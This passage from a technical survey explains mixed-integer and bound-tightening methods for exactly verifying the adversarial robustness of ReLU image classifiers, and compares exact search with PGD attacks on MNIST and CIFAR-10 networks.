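That constraint comes in two versions. One requires the correct label to lose to the target, $z_t \geq z_y$. The other requires the target to win outright, $z_t \geq z_i$ for every other label $i$. They can give different answers. Take an invented classifier with one input, starting at $x = 0$, and logits

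$$A = 0, \qquad B = x - 1, \qquad C = 2x - 3.$$

A is correct at the start. C's score catches up with A's at $x = 1.5$, but B's score is already 0.5 there, and C's doesn't catch up with B's until $x = 2$. The minimum distortion with C as the target is therefore 1.5 under the first version and 2 under the second.

The untargeted answer is 1 under both, because B ties with A there. In general, if any wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one, the highest-scoring wrong label wins or ties. So the choice can change the result for a particular target, but not the shortest of the $K-1$ distances.

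*FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for formulations that solvers finish faster. One of its test problems is to find the smallest $L_1$ change that makes a network predict a chosen wrong label. The program only requires that label to score at least as high as the correct one, so the network could give its solution some third label. The best formulation found keeps this constraint unchanged. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, by contrast, the penalty reaches zero only when the target label scores at least as high as every other label. Comparing the attack's distances with the optimum of the looser program would therefore make the attack look worse than it is.

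### The 20% rule

Fischetti and Jo solved for one target per image, which they chose by adding 5 to the correct digit and keeping the last digit of the sum, so a 0 had to be classified as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. Aftabi and colleagues used the same targets in 2024. Using one target takes one solve per image instead of nine, but another digit may require a much smaller change, so the distance found is only an upper bound on the untargeted minimum distortion.

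Both papers also require the target to score at least 20% above every other digit:

$$z_t \geq 1.2\, z_j \quad \text{for every } j \neq t.$$

This does what it should when the scores are positive. It breaks down at zero and below, as one can see by giving all the other labels the same score:

| Score of every other label | Lowest target score that satisfies the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | target wins |
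| 0 | 0 | tie |
| −1 | −1.2 | target loses |

Fischetti and Jo's model, as they wrote it, applies a ReLU to the output layer too, so scores cannot be negative, but they can be zero. An input that makes all ten outputs zero satisfies all nine constraints, even though no digit then scores higher than the others. Requiring the target's output to exceed some small positive number would exclude this case.

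A percentage is also an odd measure of confidence for ordinary logits, because adding 10 to every logit changes neither the prediction nor the softmax probabilities but can change whether the rule is satisfied. Logits of 1.2 and 1 satisfy it, but 11.2 and 11 do not. Cheng and colleagues avoided both problems with the additive condition $z_t \geq z_j + \ln \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the required ratio of probabilities. For example, a probability 20% higher requires a logit about 0.18 higher.

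Even then, the minimum probability that $\alpha$ guarantees depends on the number of labels. Cheng and colleagues write that $\alpha = 25$ leaves only inputs that the network classifies with a probability above 0.95. That is right for two labels, where the minimum is 25/26, or about 0.96. With ten labels, the other nine could each have a probability of 1/34, leaving 25/34, or about 0.74, for the top label.

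### One program for all wrong labels

Binary variables can express "or" just as they express the two states of a ReLU. Cheng and colleagues gave each wrong label $j$ a binary variable $c_j$ and wrote

$$z_j \geq z_y - M(1 - c_j), \qquad \sum_{j \neq y} c_j \geq k.$$

If $c_j = 1$, label $j$ must score at least as high as the correct label. If $c_j = 0$, the inequality has no effect, provided that $M$ is at least the largest possible value of $z_y - z_j$. Setting $k = 1$ gives the untargeted condition. Their experiments used $k = 2$, so at least two wrong labels had to match or beat the correct one. The smallest change that achieves this can be larger than the minimum distortion.

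Tjeng and colleagues instead introduce a variable $w$ for the highest wrong logit and require it to exceed the correct one. They use the same constraints as for a max-pooling unit. If $l_j$ is a lower bound on the logit of label $j$, and $U_j$ is the largest upper bound among the other wrong labels, the full set is

$$
\begin{aligned}
& w \geq z_j && \text{for every } j \neq y, \\
& w \leq z_j + (1 - a_j)(U_j - l_j) && \text{for every } j \neq y, \\
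& \textstyle\sum_{j \neq y} a_j = 1, \quad a_j \in \{0, 1\}, \\
& w > z_y.
\end{aligned}
$$

The selector that equals 1 marks the wrong label with the highest logit. The solver chooses the selectors together with the input, so one solve covers all $K-1$ labels.

The first line can be dropped when the aim is only to find an error. Without it, $w$ could be lower than the highest wrong logit, but it still could not exceed the selected label's logit, so $w > z_y$ still means that the selected label beats the correct one. The remaining lines have the same structure as Cheng and colleagues' version with $k = 1$.

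Tjeng and colleagues also allow a set $T$ of acceptable wrong labels. One way to encode this is to give selectors only to the labels in $T$ and keep $w \geq z_i$ for every label, so that a label in $T$ must have the highest score. A search could then test, for example, whether a small change makes a classifier label a stop sign as any of the speed-limit signs.

The program in Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, moves the comparison into the objective:

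$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v = \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x') - z_y(x').$$

The variable $v$ is the largest margin, and the network is robust at $x$ exactly when the optimum is below zero. The inner maximum still needs selectors. Unlike a yes-or-no program, though, this one gives useful numbers even if the solver runs out of time.

As printed, this program also applies a ReLU to the output layer, which matters if the real classifier compares raw logits. For example, the ReLU would turn raw scores of −1 for the correct label and −2 for all the others into zeros. The optimum would then be at least zero, and the input would count as not robust even if no adversarial example exists. The ReLU cannot make a non-robust input count as robust, because it never reverses the order of two numbers. If a wrong label has the higher raw score, $v$ is still at least zero.

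To run the experiment, Bosman and colleagues had to translate the label choice for a solver that can reuse earlier searches but does not accept indicator constraints, which apply only when a binary variable has a given value. In the exported program, each label has a nonnegative variable $r_j$ that must be zero when its binary variable $a_j$ is 1. A further constraint typically sets all but one of the $a_j$ to 1. They replaced each indicator constraint with

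$$r_j + M a_j \leq M, \qquad r_j \geq 0,$$

where $M$ is the known upper bound on $r_j$, or 100 if the file contains none. The fallback is safe only if $r_j$ can never exceed 100. Otherwise it can lead to a false proof of robustness, like any bound that is too narrow.

### Specifications with "or" in them

Verification tools have to accept many kinds of questions, so they read the condition on the outputs from a separate file. This condition usually describes the violation rather than the desired property. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes Tjeng and colleagues' software as adding the complement of the wanted output set as a constraint, computing the largest disturbance the network tolerates, and comparing that with the allowed range. When the wanted set is "the correct label wins", the complement is an "or" over the wrong labels, requiring at least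 one of them to score at least as high as the correct label.

The annual competition for these tools uses a common format called VNN-LIB. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a specification defines a counterexample through groups of conditions: everything within a group must hold, and at least one group must hold. For robustness on a box of inputs, the output part can be written as

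$$(z_1 \geq z_y) \;\text{ or }\; (z_2 \geq z_y) \;\text{ or }\; \dots$$

with one group for each wrong label. To require that a particular target wins, one puts its $K-1$ comparisons into a single group. A tool answers either with an input that satisfies the specification or with a proof that there is none. The file leaves open how the tool handles the "or", which it can do with selectors or with a separate search for each group.

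Version 1.0 of the format could not express linear arithmetic, so users could not directly state a safety margin such as $z_j \geq z_y + 0.1$, although lowering the bias of every wrong logit by 0.1 has the same effect. It also could not apply the same network twice, which ruled out Cheng and colleagues' question from 2017, because that question needs the network's output at both the original and the altered input. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several network declarations. Every benchmark in the competition's regular track came with a version 2.0 specification.

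### Eliminating labels before the search

Many wrong labels cannot have the highest logit anywhere in a small perturbation set. If the upper bound on a wrong label's logit is below the lower bound on the correct label's logit, the program can leave that label out. In the worked network, C's logit is at most 0.4 and A's is always 0.55, so C can be left out. B is then the only wrong label left, so the program doesn't need selectors. If every wrong label can be left out, the input is robust and the program doesn't need to be solved.

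As with max-pooling, a label can also drop out by comparison with another wrong label that always scores higher.

Tjeng and colleagues compute the bounds in stages. They start with a cheap method for all the candidates and record the highest lower bound found so far. Before each further calculation they check whether the label's upper bound is already below that value, and if so they discard the label. Only the survivors get the slower and tighter method. The average results for three classifiers of handwritten digits, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1, were:

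| Classifier | ReLUs | Wrong labels eliminated | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained to lower a proven limit on the worst-case loss | 4,804 | 6.57 | 2.43 |
| Same layout, trained on examples from PGD | 4,804 | 3.14 | 5.86 |
| One hidden layer, trained with a limit from semidefinite programming | 500 | 0 | 9 |

The first two networks have the same layout, so size cannot explain the difference between them. Fewer labels can be ruled out when perturbations are larger. In networks with the first layout, each trained for its own value of $\epsilon$, the average number ruled out fell to 5.84 at 0.2, 4.57 at 0.3 and 2.67 at 0.4.

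Tjeng and colleagues went on to prove at least 69% of the test images robust for the network in the last row, so no wrong label was possible for those images. The row still shows zero because the bounds were too loose to rule out wrong labels without a search.

Comparing separate bounds on two logits loses some information. Suppose one hidden unit $h$ lies between 0 and 5, the correct logit is $h$ and a wrong one is $h - 1$. The wrong logit can reach 4 and the correct one can fall to 0, so comparing their bounds cannot eliminate the wrong label. But the wrong logit minus the correct one is always −1, so a bound on the difference does eliminate it. Because the last layer is linear, bounding $z_j - z_y$ takes no more computation than bounding the two logits separately.

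Elimination doesn't change the answer to whether an adversarial example exists, but when none exists, it can change the worst margin the program finds. If the inputs of the worked network may change by only 0.01, B reaches at most 0.12, a margin of −0.43. C stays at 0.4, which gives the true worst margin of −0.15. A program without C would return −0.43 instead. Anyone who wants to know how close the network came to an error has to keep labels like C or account for them separately.

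### Ties and safety margins

Tjeng and colleagues' definition includes the strict inequality $w > z_y$, but mixed-integer solvers accept only "at least" and "at most" constraints. This restriction makes sense when searching for the nearest adversarial example, because a strict inequality can leave no nearest one. In the worked network, B ties with A at a distance of 0.1875 and beats it at distances just above that, so there is no smallest distance at which B strictly wins.

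One remedy is to let a tie count as an error. The program then has a solution, and its distance is the limit that strict adversarial examples approach. The other is to require a lead of some $\delta > 0$:

$$z_t \geq z_y + \delta.$$

In the worked network, requiring a lead of $\delta$ raises the minimum distance to $0.1875 + \delta/4$, which is 0.19 for $\delta = 0.01$. But if the required lead is too large, the program misses errors. Within the box of radius 0.2, B wins by at most 0.05, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the program has no solution. This proves only that no input in the box is wrong by 0.1 or more. The 20% rule fails in the same way here, because it requires B to reach 0.66 and B cannot exceed 0.6.

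When the margin is the objective, ties matter only if the optimum is exactly zero. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, apply the method to networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. With two labels there is only one wrong label, so no "or" is needed. For a state that the network calls safe, they minimise the safe logit minus the unsafe one. They count the result as a guarantee only if the minimum is strictly positive and the solver has closed the gap between its best solution and its bound. They classify ties as unsafe.

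Under this convention, reaching a tie changes the label if the starting state is safe but not if it is unsafe. Their program for the nearest change accepts a tie in both cases, but the distance it returns is still a valid radius within which the label stays the same.

In a power grid, the correct label may also change within the perturbation set, because a small increase in load can make a safe state unsafe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore propose using conventional grid calculations to check each input the solver finds, and counting it as an adversarial example only if the network's new label is wrong. For images, researchers usually assume that $\epsilon$ is small enough for the correct label to stay the same.

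Near-ties also caused trouble in the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only to within a small tolerance. One tool could prove that no counterexample existed while another submitted one that satisfied only the loosened version, and in principle both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to obey its limits exactly and ran the network on it themselves. If the outputs satisfied the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer could not be used against a tool that claimed a proof. This matters because a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10.

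### Highest margin and highest loss

The cross-entropy loss that PGD usually climbs depends only on the margins:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{m_j}\Big).$$

Let $m$ be the largest of the margins $m_j$. One of the $K-1$ terms in the sum equals $e^m$ and none is larger, so

$$\log(1 + e^m) \;\leq\; L \;\leq\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^m\big).$$

The left side is at least $\max(0, m)$. On the right, neither 1 nor $e^m$ exceeds $e^{\max(0,m)}$, so the sum inside the logarithm is at most $K e^{\max(0,m)}$. This gives the simpler bounds

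$$\max(0, m) \;\leq\; L \;\leq\; \max(0, m) + \log K.$$

Once the solver has found the input with the largest margin in the perturbation set, no other input in the set can have a loss more than $\log K$ higher. With ten labels, $\log K$ is about 2.3. The earlier pair of bounds tightens this limit to $\log(K-1)$, which is zero for two labels, so in that case maximising the margin also maximises the loss.

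The bounds also mean that the loss alone does not always determine whether a prediction is correct. With ten labels, a loss above $\log 10$ (about 2.3) guarantees a misclassification and a loss below $\log 2$ (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, but a loss between these values is compatible with either.

The worked network falls in that range. Its loss is 0.989 at the adversarial example $(0.4, 0.7)$. The highest loss in the box is 1.034, at $(0.8, 0.3)$, where the prediction is correct. The loss is high there because B and C both score only slightly below A. Even an attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would therefore end at a correctly classified input and miss the error. An attack with several restarts should check the label at the end of every run, not just the run with the highest loss.

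The targeted solves can give close upper and lower bounds on the worst loss. If $m_j^*$ is the highest margin that label $j$ reaches anywhere in the set, the loss is at most $\log(1 + \sum_j e^{m_j^*})$. In the worked network, the highest margins are 0.05 for B and −0.15 for C, so the upper bound is 1.069. The loss at the input where B's margin is highest gives a lower bound of 0.989, and the true maximum is 1.034.

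### One joint program or several targeted ones

A joint program describes the network once and searches for all the wrong labels together. Setting one of its selectors to 1 turns it into the targeted program for that label, so a solver that branches on the selectors first carries out much the same $K-1$ searches. However, the solver can immediately use a good result for one label to narrow the search for the others. If it finds an input where B wins by 0.05, it can discard every case in which no label could win by more than that. A series of targeted solves can share results too, but the user has to pass them from one solve to the next. For example, after finding an adversarial example at distance 0.1, the user can limit the remaining solves to distances below 0.1.

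The joint program has a looser LP relaxation, because the selectors can take fractional values as well. Suppose we had not eliminated C from the worked network. Adding up the limits on the two ReLUs puts B between 0 and 1.1, and C lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so the selector constraints include

$$w \leq B + 0.4\,(1 - a_B), \qquad w \leq C + 1.0\,(1 - a_C).$$

At the input $(0.8, 0.3)$, the wrong logits B and C are 0.5 and 0.4. With $a_B = 0.36$ and $a_C = 0.64$, the relaxation allows $w$ to reach 0.76, well above both, which gives a bound of 0.21 on the margin. The program for B alone has a bound of 0.05, which is the true maximum, and needs no branching. Tightening B's upper bound to its true value of 0.6 would still leave the joint bound at 0.13, but eliminating C would close the gap to the true maximum.

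Targeted solves can also run in parallel, and they show which labels the network confuses. If the question is only whether an adversarial example exists, one successful solve is enough, and a quick gradient attack can suggest which label to try first. A proof of robustness must cover all the remaining labels, and each targeted solve may have to split the same ReLUs again. That repetition is modest when elimination leaves two or three labels, as in the first of Tjeng and colleagues' networks. It favours the joint program when hundreds remain, if the bounds on the logits are tight enough to keep the selectors from making the relaxation too loose.

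## Tighter bounds and the first exact counts of what gradient attacks miss, 2017 to 2019

Regardless of how a program handles the wrong labels, the solver must determine which unstable ReLUs are on. Good bounds establish whether most ReLUs are on or off before the search begins. Between 2017 and 2019, better bounds made exact search fast enough to run on a whole test set of 10,000 images, so researchers could count for the first time how many adversarial examples a gradient attack had missed.

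### Why solve time follows the unstable ReLUs

A ReLU whose input keeps one sign over the whole perturbation set needs no binary variable, so the solver never has to split on it. If the other $k$ ReLUs are unstable, there are at most $2^k$ activation patterns, however many ReLUs the network has. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) say in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which require branching, will probably be much easier to search than a network with 200 ReLUs that all require it.

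Tjeng and colleagues measured this on five classifiers of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The counts and times are averages per image.

| Classifier | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained to lower a proven limit on the loss | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, same training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
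| Two hidden layers, trained on PGD examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite limit | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

The second and third networks have the same layout, yet the third took almost 40 times as long. The number of unstable ReLUs is only a rough guide to the time taken. The network in the last row was the slowest of the five, although it had little more than half as many unstable ReLUs as the third. It was also the only one for which the bounds could not eliminate any wrong labels.

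The solver usually explores far fewer cases than the worst case of $2^k$. Fifty-five unstable ReLUs allow about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ patterns, but on the 400-ReLU network the solver did not branch for at least half the images, and it explored no more than three cases for 95% of them. The hardest image took 103,481 cases, so averages hide a small number of images that need far more computation than the rest.

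The number of unstable ReLUs also depends on $\epsilon$. In the small convolutional network trained for $\epsilon = 0.1$, the number rose sharply once $\epsilon$ passed 0.102, so training had made the network easy to search only for perturbations up to about that size.

### Interval arithmetic and linear programs

The cheapest way to bound a unit is interval arithmetic. Suppose a unit computes $\sum_i w_i v_i + b$, and each $v_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound:

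$$u = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i + b.$$

Swapping the bounds gives the lower limit. Applying the ReLU to both limits then gives the input bounds for the next layer. The whole calculation takes a few matrix multiplications.

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds in the first layer for a box of inputs, because each pixel can vary independently of the others. In later layers the bounds are usually too loose, because they are computed as if all units could reach their extremes together, which units that depend on the same pixels cannot always do.

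The worked network shows this at $\epsilon = 0.15$. Here $x_1$ lies between 0.45 and 0.75 and $x_2$ between 0.35 and 0.65, so the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.4. That gives $h_1 \leq 0.4$ and $h_2 \leq 0.2$, and since $B = h_1 + 2h_2$,

$$B \leq 0.4 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.8.$$

Logit A is always 0.55, so this bound cannot rule out B. But $h_1$ reaches 0.4 only at $d = 0.4$ and $h_2$ reaches 0.2 only at $d = -0.2$, so no input reaches both values.

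A linear program keeps track of the shared input. To bound a unit, one writes down the limits on the pixels and the linear equations of every earlier layer, replaces each unstable ReLU with its triangle, and asks for the largest and then the smallest value that the unit's input can take. In the worked network, the upper edges of the two triangles are

$$h_1 \leq \tfrac{2}{3}(d + 0.2), \qquad h_2 \leq \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4 - d).$$

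Adding the first to twice the second cancels $d$ and leaves $B \leq 0.4$, so $B$ can never reach 0.55. This proves that the classifier is robust at this $\epsilon$ without any branching.

Interval arithmetic alone proves this network robust only up to $\epsilon \approx 0.108$, while the LP proves it robust up to 0.1875, the true minimum distortion. The LP bound is exact here by luck, because B depends on a single number $d$ and only adds ReLUs with positive weights. The relaxed maximum therefore falls at one end of the range of $d$, where the relaxation and the real network give the same value. In the earlier one-input example, which subtracts a ReLU, the relaxed maximum was 4.5 and the true maximum was 0.5.

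LP bounds take far more computation than interval bounds. Each unit can require two linear programs, and the layers must be processed in order because the triangle relaxations in one layer depend on the bounds from the previous layer. Later tools replaced most of these linear programs with bound propagation on graphics processors.

A third option, used by Cheng and colleagues and by Fischetti and Jo, keeps the binary variables of the earlier layers and solves a mixed-integer program for every bound. This gives the tightest possible range for each unit, but the time can grow exponentially with depth. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the solver has a valid upper bound at every moment, so stopping it early still gives a useful result, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues had written.

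### Progressive tightening

More time spent on bounds means less time spent on the main search, and the other way round. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that some of the time spent on bounds buys nothing. Once a ReLU's upper bound is zero or less, the program says $y = 0$, and $l$ and $u$ no longer appear in it. Tightening them further cannot improve the formulation. Their procedure, progressive tightening, therefore handles each ReLU like this:

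1. Compute the upper bound with interval arithmetic. If it is zero or less, the unit is always off, so stop.
2. Compute the lower bound with interval arithmetic. If it is zero or more, the unit is always on, so stop.
3. Compute the upper bound with a linear program, and stop if it is zero or less.
4. Compute the lower bound with a linear program, and stop if it is zero or more.
5. Otherwise, treat the unit as unstable, give it a binary variable and use the tightest bounds found so far.

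Suppose the worked network had another ReLU that received $B - 0.5$. At $\epsilon = 0.15$, interval bounds put its input between −0.5 and 0.3, so the first two steps don't determine whether the unit is on or off. The linear program in the third step lowers the upper bound to −0.1, so the unit is always off and the fourth step is unnecessary.

The procedure accepts any list of methods ordered from fast to slow, so one can insert others between intervals and linear programs.

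### What each improvement contributed

Tjeng and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out how much each mattered. The task was to decide, for every MNIST test image, whether the small convolutional network trained for $\epsilon = 0.1$ had an adversarial example within that distance. They used Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight processor cores.

| Version | Computing bounds | Main search | Total | Cases explored (mean) |
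|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 |
| Bounds valid for all images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The second row explores exactly as many cases as the first. Progressive tightening therefore halved the time without making the program any weaker.

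In the third row, the bounds hold for any valid image, and the program imposes the limit on the perturbation only afterwards. Like Fischetti and Jo's bounds, they need to be calculated only once for all images. The time in the row excludes the 3,593 seconds this calculation took. But many ReLUs that are stable near one image are unstable over all images, and the main search took about 700 times as long.

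For the last row, the program replaced $l$ and $u$ in each ReLU's constraints with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $-l$ and $u$, as three of the earlier groups had done. Most of the damage came before the main search, probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the loosened constraints of earlier ones, so the bounds get looser with depth. Even in the worked network at $\epsilon = 0.15$, symmetric bounds raise the relaxed maximum of B from 0.4 to 0.7, and bounds valid for all inputs raise it to 1.6. Both are above A's 0.55, so the solver would have to branch to prove what the full method proves immediately.

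The claim that the method was at least ten times faster than any earlier MILP verifier is also based on this table. The other groups had not published their code, so Tjeng and colleagues imitated each earlier verifier by switching off parts of their own program. This shows which ideas matter, but the actual programs might have done better or worse than these imitations.

The choice of solver mattered as well. On the same task:

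| Method | Adversarial examples found for | Cannot rule out errors above | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Cbc (open source) | 4.30% | 4.82% | 18.9 s |
| GLPK (open source) | 3.50% | 7.30% | 35.8 s |
| PGD | 4.11% | – | – |

With GLPK, the exact method found fewer adversarial examples than PGD because the solver reached the 20-minute limit on almost 4% of the images.

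The largest network in the study was a colour-image classifier with 107,496 units, trained on CIFAR-10. On average, only 1,906 of the units were unstable. When each colour value could change by at most 8/255, the solver took a mean of 15 seconds and hit the time limit on 0.31% of the images. No complete verifier had previously handled a network near that size. However, training had aimed to make the worst-case loss easy to bound, and the resulting network misclassified 72.93% of the unmodified test images. The experiment showed that a network of this size can be easy to search, but ordinary, accurate networks of the same size remained out of reach.

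On the older task of finding the minimum $L_\infty$ distortion in small digit classifiers, the method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although the Reluplex times came from another group's paper. Incomplete methods prove a lower bound on the minimum distortion without searching for an adversarial example. On these networks, the best of them gave a bound less than half the exact minimum under $L_\infty$.

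Incomplete methods were still useful alongside the exact one. On the slowest network in the first table, one of them proved robustness for 372 images that the solver had timed out on.

### Training networks that are easier to search

Since stable ReLUs are cheap, one can also train a network to have more of them. Xiao and colleagues add a term to the training loss for each ReLU,

$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u),$$

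where $l$ and $u$ are the bounds on its input. If both bounds have the same sign, their product is positive and the term approaches −1. If the signs differ, the product is negative and the term is higher, so training pushes the bounds to the same side of zero. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, because the term has to be cheap and have a useful gradient. Intervals overestimate the number of unstable ReLUs (by 128.5% in the third layer of their digit classifiers, although a refined version kept this below 37%), but they never miss one.

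Small weights also slow the solver down. Xiao and colleagues first trained a digit classifier on PGD examples alone. With an hour per image, the solver proved 19% of 100 sampled images robust at $\epsilon = 0.1$. After they penalised large weights and set small ones to zero, it proved 89% of the full test set robust with a limit of two minutes per image. Removing ReLUs that were rarely needed raised this to 91.6%, at 6.4 seconds per image. With the stability term, the solver proved 94.3% robust at 0.49 seconds per image. In all their tests, the stability term made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

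The first three versions had test accuracies of 99.17%, 98.99% and 98.94%, so the loss of ordinary accuracy was small for this task. But this approach produces a new network that is easy to check, so it doesn't help someone who has to find the worst inputs of a network already in use.

### What NP-completeness implies

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, stated that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that if a suitable input exists, there is short evidence of it that can be checked quickly. It also means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every other problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

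The result is right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the original proof had gaps. That proof proposed the input itself as the evidence, without showing that the input's coordinates could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which lets a linear program find a matching input or show that none exists. They also proved that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

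A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, makes the hardness easy to see. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause says that at least one of three conditions is true, and each condition is a variable or its negation. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for every variable. If $v_1, v_2, v_3$ are the values of the three conditions in a clause (the input, or 1 minus the input for a negation), the clause adds

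$$\tfrac{2}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \max\big(0,\, v_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) \;-\; \max\big(0,\, \tfrac{v_1 + v_2 + v_3}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\big)$$

to the output. With inputs of 0 and 1 and $t$ true conditions, the first part is $t/3$. The second part subtracts $(t-1)/3$ if $t$ is at least 1 and nothing if $t$ is 0. A true clause therefore contributes exactly 1/3 and a false one contributes 0. Fractional inputs do not help, since rounding each of them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. With $m$ clauses, the maximum output is $m/3$ exactly when some assignment makes all of them true, so a program that could always find the worst input of a ReLU network could also solve 3-SAT.

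Soltanalian shows that the difficulty of such networks does not depend on perfectly tuned weights, assuming that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Even with random noise added to every weight and bias, the problem does not become easy in the worst case. But the networks still encode logic puzzles, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

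NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network (unless P equals NP), but a solver may still need no branching for most images. Sälzer and Lange also note that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Once stable units have become linear, only the unstable ones count towards that limit, which is consistent with the timings above.

NP-completeness also does not imply that the time must grow exponentially. Proving that requires a stronger assumption, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) used the hypothesis to argue that listing all the linear regions of a network is essentially the best possible method when time is measured against the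 number of inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so this argument no longer supports that conclusion. The paper's NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

The refutation does not prove that a much better method exists, either. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The refutation has not made verifiers faster so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

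### Measured against the nearest adversarial example

Carlini and colleagues were the first to compare an attack with exact search. They used Reluplex, an SMT solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Their network had three layers of 24 ReLUs and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels for 10 images, and started each from the example that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found. They repeated the experiment on a second network of the same size, trained on PGD examples.

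Many searches ran out of time:

| Network and distance | Finished | Attack's mean distance | Shortest distance (mean) | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Trained on PGD examples, $L_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Trained on PGD examples, $L_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The distances and improvements cover only the searches that finished. For the ordinary network under $L_1$, only 6 of the 90 finished, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

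The gap varied widely around the average. In many cases the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's, and these large gaps tended to occur on the same images. For one image of a 9, the nearest examples were between 21% and 47% closer than the attack's. Apparently, when the attack starts in a poor direction from an image, it does so for most target labels.

The 38 finished searches on the ordinary network may not be typical. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 for these and 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish where an adversarial example was close. Including the unfinished searches, with the best distance found before time ran out, lowers the mean improvement to 6%. This is a lower limit, because longer searches might have found closer examples.

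The same data gave one of the first proofs that a defence worked. For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, training on PGD examples raised the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of the 35, however, the training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the second network was so much easier to search. They suspected that it made less use of its ReLUs' nonlinearity, but they found no significant difference in how many ReLUs switched between an image and its adversarial example. That comparison covered only two inputs, while a solver has to consider every ReLU that might switch anywhere in between. Tjeng and colleagues later found that training on PGD examples makes many more ReLUs provably stable, which may explain the difference.

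### Counting the images that PGD missed

The second measurement fixed the perturbation size and counted the images with adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and the solver on every MNIST test image, using four networks that had 4,804 ReLUs each and were trained for different values of $\epsilon$. The solver determined for every image whether an adversarial example existed, so its error rates are exact. A full run for $\epsilon = 0.1$ took about ten hours.

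An image that the network misclassifies without any change counts as an error for both methods. To see how good the attack is, one has to subtract these images, since no search is necessary to find them. The last column does this:

| $\epsilon$ | Wrong without any change | Wrong after PGD | Wrong after exact search | Attackable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
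| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, the network correctly classified 249 images that had an adversarial example within that distance ($4.38 - 1.89 = 2.49\%$ of 10,000). PGD found an adversarial example for 222 of them and missed 27. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, PGD missed 976 of 2,285 such images.

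The absolute difference at 0.1 is 0.27 percentage points, too little to change anyone's opinion of the network. At 0.4 it is almost 10 points, which could easily reverse a comparison of two defences. On every network tested, the solver also found an adversarial example for each image that PGD had broken.

These networks are unusual because they were trained to minimise a proven upper bound on the loss. But PGD missed a similar share, 12% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, on the 400-ReLU network, which was trained with PGD examples.

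### Basins of attraction

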